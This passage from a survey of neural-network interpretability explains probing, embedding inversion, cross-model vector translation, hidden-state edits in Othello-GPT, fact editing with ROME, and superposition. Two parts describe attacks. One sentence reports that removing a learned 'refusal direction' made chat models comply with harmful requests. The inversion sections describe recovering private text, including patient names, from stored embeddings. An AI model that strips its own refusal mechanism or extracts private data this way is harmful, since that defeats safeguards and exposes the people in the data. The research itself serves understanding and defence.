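| Whether a random word replaced a noun or verb | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses changed places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 75.4 |

Averaged word vectors do well on tense because English often repeats it within a sentence. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can succeed without locating the main verb. The untrained network gives a stronger reason for caution about probes. It spotted replaced words 73.3% of the time, and training it to translate didn't improve on that, so whatever the probe detects here comes from the word vectors and the network's architecture. People made understandable mistakes on this task, but Conneau and colleagues could see no clear reason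 for many of the network's errors.

The most surprising result is the autoencoder's score of 17.5% on word content. It was trained to reproduce sentences, but the probe could seldom identify which word a sentence contained. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector stores the words in a complex form that their probe, a small neural network, could not easily read. Adi and colleagues had seen a milder drop in their largest autoencoder and explained it differently. They suggested that the decoder, which writes out the sentence, may have become so good at predicting English that the vector no longer had to supply every word.

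### Rebuilding the text

One can test whether a sentence embedding retains the sentence's words by trying to recover details that nobody could guess, such as names and dates. Researchers call this embedding inversion. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study, defines it as finding a model that takes an embedding and generates a text approximately equal to the original.

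Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, assumed an attacker who has a vector e and can run the encoder φ, the model that produced it, on any text. The attacker wants the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e)

Morris and colleagues trained a language model on millions of passages paired with their embeddings, so that it could reconstruct a passage from its embedding. Trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ passages of 32 tokens. The model's first guesses contained about two-thirds of the right words, but none matched the original exactly.

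A second model then corrects the guess. It takes the target vector, the current guess and its vector, and the difference between the two vectors. It writes a new guess, the encoder embeds that, and the cycle repeats. One test sentence described a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had him born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974, and its cosine with the target was 0.85. The second had the right month and year but the wrong day and town, and its cosine was 0.99. The third was wrong only in its punctuation, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

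The method works much better if it keeps several candidate guesses in each round and continues with those closest to the target. These are the percentages of passages that it recovered exactly, for texts of the kind it was trained on:

| Encoder | Average length in tokens | First guess | 50 rounds, one candidate | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
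| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The corrections depend on the vector. A version of the corrector that was not given the embeddings of its own guesses recovered only 4.2% of passages after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the full version. Starting from random tokens instead of a sensible first guess made almost no difference. So the vector determines the content of the recovered text, including details such as the day of the month, while the language model makes it fluent.

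Recovery falls steeply with length, but the vector's limited capacity can't be the whole reason. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 15 bits, so 81 tokens take about 1,200 bits, while an ada-002 vector has 1,536 numbers, or about 24,600 bits at 16 bits each. The average cosine between the final guess and the target was 0.99 at both lengths, which suggests that a small error in a long passage hardly changes the vector, so the corrector has little information for fixing it. Even at 81 tokens, the final guesses overlapped heavily with the original words (a score of 84 out of 100). Morris and colleagues did not test passages longer than 128 tokens, although people commonly embed much longer ones.

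Inverters can also recover some text from the embeddings of newer encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same kind of inverter for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed and tested it on texts of 60–80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of short pieces of code from the OpenAI embeddings. The rates for Mistral's model were lower in every category.

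These numbers don't show that encoders have become safer since 2023. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction with a single candidate, and recovered just 9.0% of the Wikipedia passages even from GTR-base, whereas Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% of theirs. The training texts also differed. An inversion rate is a lower limit on how much text can be recovered, and it depends on how hard the attacker tries. The high rate for health prompts may partly reflect stock phrasing, such as questions about the symptoms of something. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run a control without the embedding, which would have measured this effect.

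Exact reconstruction is about the strongest possible evidence that a text can be recovered from its embedding, but it does not make the vector readable to a person. Morris and colleagues' inverter has some 235 million weights and calls the encoder in every round. The result does not assign a meaning to any coordinate or direction, and a person looking at the glass artist's vector could not find his birthday in it.

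### Translating between two models' vectors

The inverter needs access to the encoder, but an attacker who steals vectors from an unknown model may be able to align them with the vectors of a model they can access. This should be possible if the two models arrange sentences in roughly the same way relative to one another, even though they give the same sentence quite different vectors. For models built on different base networks, the cosine between the two vectors is close to zero, as one would expect if the coordinates are arbitrary.

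Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this without a single text embedded by both models. Their translator, vec2vec, maps vectors from either model into a shared space and out again into the other model's space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. That alone would allow a vector about cats to become a perfectly realistic vector about tax law. Three further penalties discourage this:

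- A vector that goes into the shared space and back out to its own model must return unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other space and back again must also return unchanged.
- The dot products between vectors must stay the same after translation.

To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated a vector and looked for its nearest neighbour among the other model's vectors for 8,192 texts. Between models with different base networks, the nearest neighbour was the right text 82–100% of the time, compared with almost never without translation. When they removed the penalty on dot products for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

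Jha and colleagues read this result as support for a strong form of the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that large networks converge on the same representation. The evidence is good for English text similar to the training data. On medical records, the right text ranked first in only 1–60% of cases for models with different base networks. With CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, the figure ranged from 0 to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues picked the best of several runs. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns the embedding spaces with linear transformations.

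The shared structure consists of relations between vectors and doesn't show what any single coordinate represents, but it is enough to extract content. Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 50 company emails from one model's space to another's, then used an existing inverter to reconstruct the text. For some pairs of models, another language model judged that the output revealed information about up to 80% of the emails. The reconstructions were rough; for example, an expense report awaiting approval came back as an upcoming expense statement.

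### What a search engine can get from one vector

An inverter can take hours to train and many steps to run. A search engine computes the dot product of the query's vector with each document's vector and returns the documents with the highest scores. There is a proven limit on what this simple rule can do.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions d the vectors need if, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query is to return exactly that set. All vectors have length 1, and each document in the set must outscore each document outside it by at least 2γ, a safety margin. Then

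(number of sets of k documents) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof starts with two different sets S and T, a document i that is only in S, and a document j that is only in T. Document i scores at least 2γ above j on the query for S, and at least 2γ below j on the query for T. Subtracting the query for T from the query for S, and j from i, therefore gives two vectors whose dot product is at least 4γ. The document vectors have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart, and the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the radius to the power d, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit.

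With a margin of γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 11^d. A hundred documents form 4,950 pairs, so the minimum is four dimensions, since 11³ is 1,331 and 11⁴ is 14,641. The minimum is 425 dimensions for all sets of 100 documents out of a million, and 3,296 for all sets of 1,000. Vectors for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

The theorem's limit depends on requiring that *every* set be retrievable, and nobody would ever ask for most sets of 1,000 documents. Weller and colleagues reply that queries increasingly combine conditions ("novels from 1849 or by George Sand"), which makes requests for unusual sets more common. They also concede that the theorem doesn't identify which sets will fail and doesn't cover searches that tolerate some mistakes.

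In a more telling practical test, they wrote 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right answers among their top 100. With only 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two, while a language model that received all the documents as text answered every query correctly. The theorem can't explain the failure on 46 documents, because 12 dimensions are enough for them when the vectors are optimised directly, and the models' vectors have at least 1,024. The encoders don't arrange long lists of likes so that a dot product can pick out one item. The test doesn't show whether the vectors lack the items or contain them in a form that a dot product can't pick out.

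BM25, an older method that matches keywords, came close to a perfect score on the same task. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, below the scores of most of the embedding models.

### Explaining a similarity score

Even when a search works, users may want to know why two texts match. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that a high similarity score may reflect the same meaning, a related topic, relevance to a question, or merely shared words, and that the score doesn't show which.

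One can't explain a similarity score coordinate by coordinate, because rotating all the vectors together changes how much each coordinate contributes but leaves every score the same.

Splitting the score by words works better. If two sentence vectors s and t are averages of m and n word vectors, then

s·t = (1/mn) × Σ over all word pairs of wᵢ·vⱼ

so one can list exactly how much each pair of words, such as "cat" and "kitten", adds to the dot product. The same sum holds for encoders that average their final hidden states. But a hidden state also carries information from the other words in the sentence, so a large term for "cat" and "kitten" may not be about cats.

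Another approach is to choose the meaning of each coordinate in advance, as Şenel and colleagues did for words. One way is to make each coordinate the answer to a question about the text, and *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) is a recent example of work on this idea. Here is an invented case with four questions:

| Question | "The clinic moved my appointment to Friday" | "My dentist cancelled on me" | "The bank opens at nine on Fridays" |
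|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about health care? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it name a day? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does it report a change of plan? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it about money? | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two sentences agree on three of the four answers, and a reader can see which three. But the vector holds only answers to the questions someone chose to ask, so a reader could not recover "dentist" or "nine" from the table. The reader also has to trust whoever or whatever answered the questions.

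### Stored vectors as private data

Storing embeddings with an outside database service may expose the text behind them, though companies often do this and some assume that keeping the text to themselves protects it. Morris and colleagues embedded hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which earlier researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. Their inverter recovered 89% of the full names and reproduced 26% of the notes exactly. They conclude that embeddings deserve the same precautions as the raw text. Elaasar and Lopes likewise recommend access controls and retention rules appropriate to the source text. An organisation that deletes a document but keeps its embedding may still hold much of the document.

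Because of vec2vec, keeping the encoder secret protects the embedded text less than it seems to, but an attacker without the encoder needs many vectors. In one test of vec2vec, 10,000 vectors from the unknown model were almost useless, while 50,000 worked nearly as well as a million.

Adding a small amount of random noise to the stored vectors is one defence. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the quality of reconstructions to 13% of its original level while lowering search quality by only about 2%. But they trained their inverter on clean vectors, and an attacker could train one on noisy vectors. They also caution that a failed reconstruction doesn't rule out coarser inferences, such as which kind of treatment a patient received.

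## Changing a representation to see whether the network uses it

To test whether a network uses the information a probe can extract from a representation, researchers change the representation partway through the network's computation and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

### Edits and controls

Researchers run the network on an input, stop at some layer, and alter the hidden state so that, if they have interpreted it correctly, it now represents something else. The remaining layers then compute the output from the altered state. The input and weights are unchanged, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

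A change in the output after an edit proves little by itself, because almost any large change to a hidden state will change the output. Researchers therefore have to predict how the output will change. If a direction stands for past tense, a push along it should make "walked" more likely than "walks", but it should not make "ran" more likely than "walked". Researchers also need to compare the edit with a random one of the same size. If deleting a property from the hidden states lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 40%, but deleting equally many random directions lowers it to 42%, the loss of the property explains almost none of the drop.

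The simplest edit adds a vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + α d

Here d is a direction and α sets how far to move the hidden state along it. Researchers call this steering when they use it to change what a model does. They often find d by subtracting the average hidden state over one set of texts from the average over another, as Marks and Tegmark did with true and false statements. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues did the same with harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

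With ordinary text it is hard to say in advance exactly what the output should become. In a board game the rules settle it.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Four discs start in the centre, leaving 60 squares to play on.

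In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, such as C4 and H6, with no board, colours or rules. Each square began with a random vector, so the network started with no information that B4 and C4 are neighbours. On new games its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. It had not simply memorised the games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training set every game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves.

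Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs, which change as discs flip, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, only slightly better than on an untrained network (about 27%). Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the seventh of the eight layers, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. But a nonlinear probe may compute the board rather than read it from the network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this objection to the study.

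Li and colleagues answered it with edits. They would pick one disc, for example a white one on E6, and change the hidden state until the probe labelled it black. With a nonlinear probe there is no single direction to add, so they used the probe's own training method in reverse. They kept the weights of the probe fixed and adjusted the hidden state in small steps:

h ← h − α × ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's error when measured against the board they wanted.

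Editing one layer was not enough because each layer also takes information from the hidden states at earlier moves. The edit leaves those states unchanged, so the next layer partly restores the true board. Editing layer 4 and every layer after it worked best. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the hidden states to scratch paper where several layers build the board and several also use it, so controlling the board representation may take edits at more than one layer.

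Li and colleagues scored each edit by comparing the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most likely moves. If the altered board allows eight moves and the network's top eight include seven of them and one illegal move, that counts as two errors, one for the missing legal move and one for the illegal move. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the hidden state unchanged. Over another 1,000 edits to boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

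The baseline for the edits was no edit rather than a random edit. This matters less than usual, because a random edit might cause errors but would be unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for a board with one chosen disc changed. The strongest evidence comes from boards that legal play cannot reach, since no training game could have shown the network which moves are legal on them.

### Mine or yours

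Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the nonlinearity came from labeling discs as black or white. They trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached 75.0%.

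A network can linearly encode whether a disc is mine or yours without linearly encoding its colour. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. If we plot m against t, the black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the white ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the black discs from the white ones. A linear probe for colour must therefore fail even if the network stores both m and t in the simplest way. The mine-or-yours code also suits the network's task, because the rule for a legal move is the same on every turn if it refers to my discs and yours.

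With a linear code, an edit is plain steering. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square to the hidden state at every layer, and got these average errors:

| Change to the board | No edit | Li's method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They also found a direction for discs that have just been flipped. Subtracting it for one such disc gave 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

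Later work supports the claim that the network tracks a board. *How High Is 0.6?* measures how much of the board can be predicted from the moves without working out any flips, for example from who last played on a square and how long ago. The evidence for a board inside the network was strongest with the mine-or-yours labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and also recovered the board layout.

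The board representation does not explain everything that Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the predicted moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the one where the board was first fully correct, and that this became more frequent towards the end of the game. With few squares left, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But edits to the board representation in late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to have more than one way to arrive at its moves.

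### Predicting orbits without gravity

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the Othello experiments that the network has a systematic understanding of the game. But understanding something usually also means being able to apply it to a new problem. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training networks a little further on new tasks. A network that has organised its inputs around the right quantities should then extrapolate from a few examples in a way that is consistent with them.

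Their main case comes from astronomy. Kepler could predict the paths of planets from the shape of their orbits, which are ellipses. Newton explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions at regular intervals. The network predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, but it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

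In a larger test, the researchers trained the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the program was applied to a comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law for every sample.

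Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of this failure on how the network received its positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so neighbouring bins had nothing in common at first. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which is too rough for computing distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave new networks the coordinates themselves, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then probed for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse:

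| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Measurements of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network saw a long history, its hidden states contained Kepler's description, and when it saw a short one, they contained Newton's. The long history also gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone does not favour Newton's description. Liu and colleagues only probed the hidden states and did not edit them, so they have not shown that the network uses the force. The network would find it hard to predict the next position without the force, though, because that position is roughly twice the present one, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force, and a network that sees only two positions has to work out that last term.

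Vafa and colleagues applied their test to Othello too. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different lists of moves that lead to the same board received the same prediction. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) already trained on Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708. The pretrained transformer was worse at giving different predictions to different boards (0.624 against 0.843). It tended to give the same prediction to different boards that allowed the same next moves.

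The results of Vafa and colleagues are compatible with the edits. Othello-GPT's board representation affects its predictions of legal moves, the only thing it was trained to produce, and the results suggest that such a network does not use the board in other tasks. Further training is an indirect test, though, because it measures what a network learns easily, and a network might represent the board but not use it after a short round of training.

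### Information that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that probes recovered properties that a task did not require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. They then probed the networks' vectors for other sentences to see whether they encoded tense. For one kind of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the training data contained all tenses and 50% for guessing.

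Most of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced those with random ones, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In a cleaner test, the task was to decide whether two made-up strings of the letters a and b start with the same letter. They inserted a c into half of the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it in the network's vectors well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of it, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

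One can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the representation and checking whether the network does worse on its task. The test is valid only if the removal succeeded.

### What is left after a deletion

Word vectors show how difficult that is. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from them by deleting the gender direction. If g is that direction, with length 1, each word vector w that should be neutral becomes

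w′ = w − (w·g) g

The new vector has no component along g, so "nurse" no longer leans towards "she" or "he" on that line.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined the result in their 2019 paper *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards men in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards women, and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. After the deletion, the groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 such words correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of 4,000 others, compared with 98.3% before.

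An invented example with two numbers per word shows why:

| | Before | After deleting the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| receptionist | (−0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| captain | (0.6, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| mechanic | (0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

The first coordinate is the gender direction. Deleting it leaves "nurse" next to "receptionist" and far from "captain", because the second coordinate varied along with the first. The deletion removed the direction people used to measure the bias, but most of the gender information remained in other directions.

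In 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published a more thorough method. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They deleted one grammatical property at a time from BERT's last hidden state, which has 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time, because in this version of the test the word was part of the input.

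| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right after random deletion | Words right after deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
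| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

BERT uses parts of speech, since deleting information about them did far more damage than deleting random directions. A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but deleting information about them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the last one.

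The researchers also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the control gives that claim little support. Deleting 738 of 768 directions badly damages the hidden state no matter which ones are chosen. When they repeated the experiment with the word hidden from BERT, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.67% after either kind of deletion.

Networks may also store one piece of information several times over. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". He trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states and found features that respond to one particular name. Deleting such a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits, compared with an average preference of 3.73. A logit is the score that the model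 converts into a probability. After fifteen of these features were deleted, 98% of the answers were still right. The features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have less effect on the answer. This is one preprint about one task in a small model, but it shows how a feature can affect the output without being necessary to it.

### Where a fact is stored

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for where in a language model a fact from the weights enters the hidden states. In the first of three runs, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle", which makes the right answer much less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore a single hidden state, at one word and one of the model's 48 layers, to its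 value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state contains enough information for the rest of the network to produce the answer.

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the last piece of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word separately. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, so Meng and colleagues proposed that these parts act as a memory that supplies facts about a subject.

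They then edited that memory. They treated a matrix W in one feed-forward part as a lookup table that turns a vector k, which stands for the subject, into a vector containing facts about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one searches for a vector v that makes the model answer "Rome" and changes the matrix so that k produces v. The simplest such change is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k)

If we multiply W′ by k, the fraction cancels and the result is Wk + v − Wk, which is v. For a vector at right angles to k, W′ gives the same result as W. ROME, the method Meng and colleagues used, also accounts for the directions other subjects use, to disturb them less. It changes weights rather than a hidden state, but its purpose is to change the vector that the layer computes for one subject.

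On a set of false facts written for the purpose, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one after every edit, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. However, in 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often fail to update facts that follow from the new one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy.

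In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a fact is stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, did not show where to edit it. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little. The choice of layer strongly affected whether an edit succeeded, but knowing the tracing result for the particular fact barely improved predictions of success. The relationship remained weak even when they made the editing task more similar to tracing. Tracing and editing seem to give different information, and a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

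Evan Hernandez and colleagues asked in 2023 how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. They replaced the whole computation between the subject's hidden state s, at a middle layer, and the final hidden state o, from which the model predicts its answer, with one linear formula per relation:

o ≈ Ws + b

W is the derivative of the output o with respect to the subject's vector s, averaged over a few examples. It also had to be scaled up, because the slope understates how much the output changes. With GPT-J, the formula gave the same answer as the model for more than 60% of subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. For other relations, such as the chief executives of companies, it mostly failed even where the model answered correctly, so the model must retrieve those facts nonlinearly.

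Inverting the formula gives an edit that should change the model's answer. To change it from France to Italy, one adds W⁻¹(o_Italy − o_France) to the subject's hidden state. These edits worked best for the relations where the formula matched the model best. Hernandez and colleagues also applied the formula in cases where misleading text in the prompt had led the model to a wrong answer. They could often still extract the right answer from the subject's hidden state, so a simple formula could recover the fact even though the model had not used it.

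### What a successful edit proves

If an edit changes the output as predicted and a random edit does not, the later layers respond to that part of the vector as the researchers' interpretation implies. Othello-GPT is close to an ideal case because the researchers could predict every legal move after an edit. For most language models, predictions are less precise, such as that the text will become more polite, and many different edits could have that effect.

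An edit can change a network's output as predicted even when the network doesn't normally use the edited direction. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in practice, although a later layer would produce a plural verb if it were 1. Singular and plural subjects differ along the diagonal direction (1, 1). To make a singular subject plural along this direction, one adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The verb becomes plural, which could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores grammatical number along the diagonal. But the diagonal distinguishes singular from plural only through the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, and the edit changes the verb only through the second,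 which is normally always 0. Makelov and colleagues argue that this can explain why edits to facts succeed in places where tracing finds nothing.

Strong edits carry a similar risk, because they can force an output by producing hidden states that no real input would produce. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the Othello edits by adding vectors at all eight layers, and warns that this maximises the steering strength but may be excessive. Swapping in values from another real input, as Engels and colleagues did with the circle of months, keeps each part of the state within its normal range, though the combination may still be new to the network.

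An edit that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. Munigety traced the name task in GPT-2 small to a few attention heads, the units that copy information from one word to another. The most important heads had almost the same effect when he reworded the prompts. But the features that responded to particular names lost much of their effect, even where they still responded to the same names, so their responses alone would not have revealed the loss.

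## Reading single neurons and learned features

Researchers can use edits to test an interpretation of a network, but they need an interpretation first. The oldest way to find one is to take a single unit, collect the inputs that make it respond most strongly, and look for what they have in common. This method mostly fails for the coordinates of a word vector, because any rotation of the space changes them.

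Neurons, the units inside a layer's feed-forward part, are more promising because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 1). If we make the quarter turn first, (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes, so a single neuron could have a meaning of its own. Most researchers had given up on this idea for language models by 2023, but some returned to it in 2026.

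### A neuron for cats and cars

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Many of its neurons clearly detected one kind of thing, such as curves or dog heads. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The paper also described a neuron for cars whose signal appeared to spread, in the next layer, over several neurons that mostly detected dogs.

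Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), the company that makes the Claude models, studied it in tiny networks that had to reproduce more features than they had room for. The simplest case has three features and two neurons. Give the features these directions, 120 degrees apart:

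d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is present, the hidden state is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network reads both features at half their true strength.

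Whether this arrangement pays depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error is then

1.5p² + 1.5p³

while a network that gives two features a neuron each and ignores the third has an average error of p. At p = 0.05 the errors are 0.004 and 0.05, so overlapping is far better. At p = 0.5 they are 0.56 and 0.5, and overlapping is worse. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks did learn such arrangements when features were rare, including triangles and pentagons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the price of the pentagon, in which two neurons stand for five concepts: when "dog" and "heart" are both active, the network may take them for "apple".

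In the triangle, the first neuron has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for the other two, so it responds to all three. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, if two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are at right angles and two dimensions are enough for two features.

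*MonoQPM* (2026) examines a trained image classifier whose structure rules out superposition in its final features, and some of those features still look polysemantic. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model, compared with rotation and other causes. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis.

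### Scoring a label

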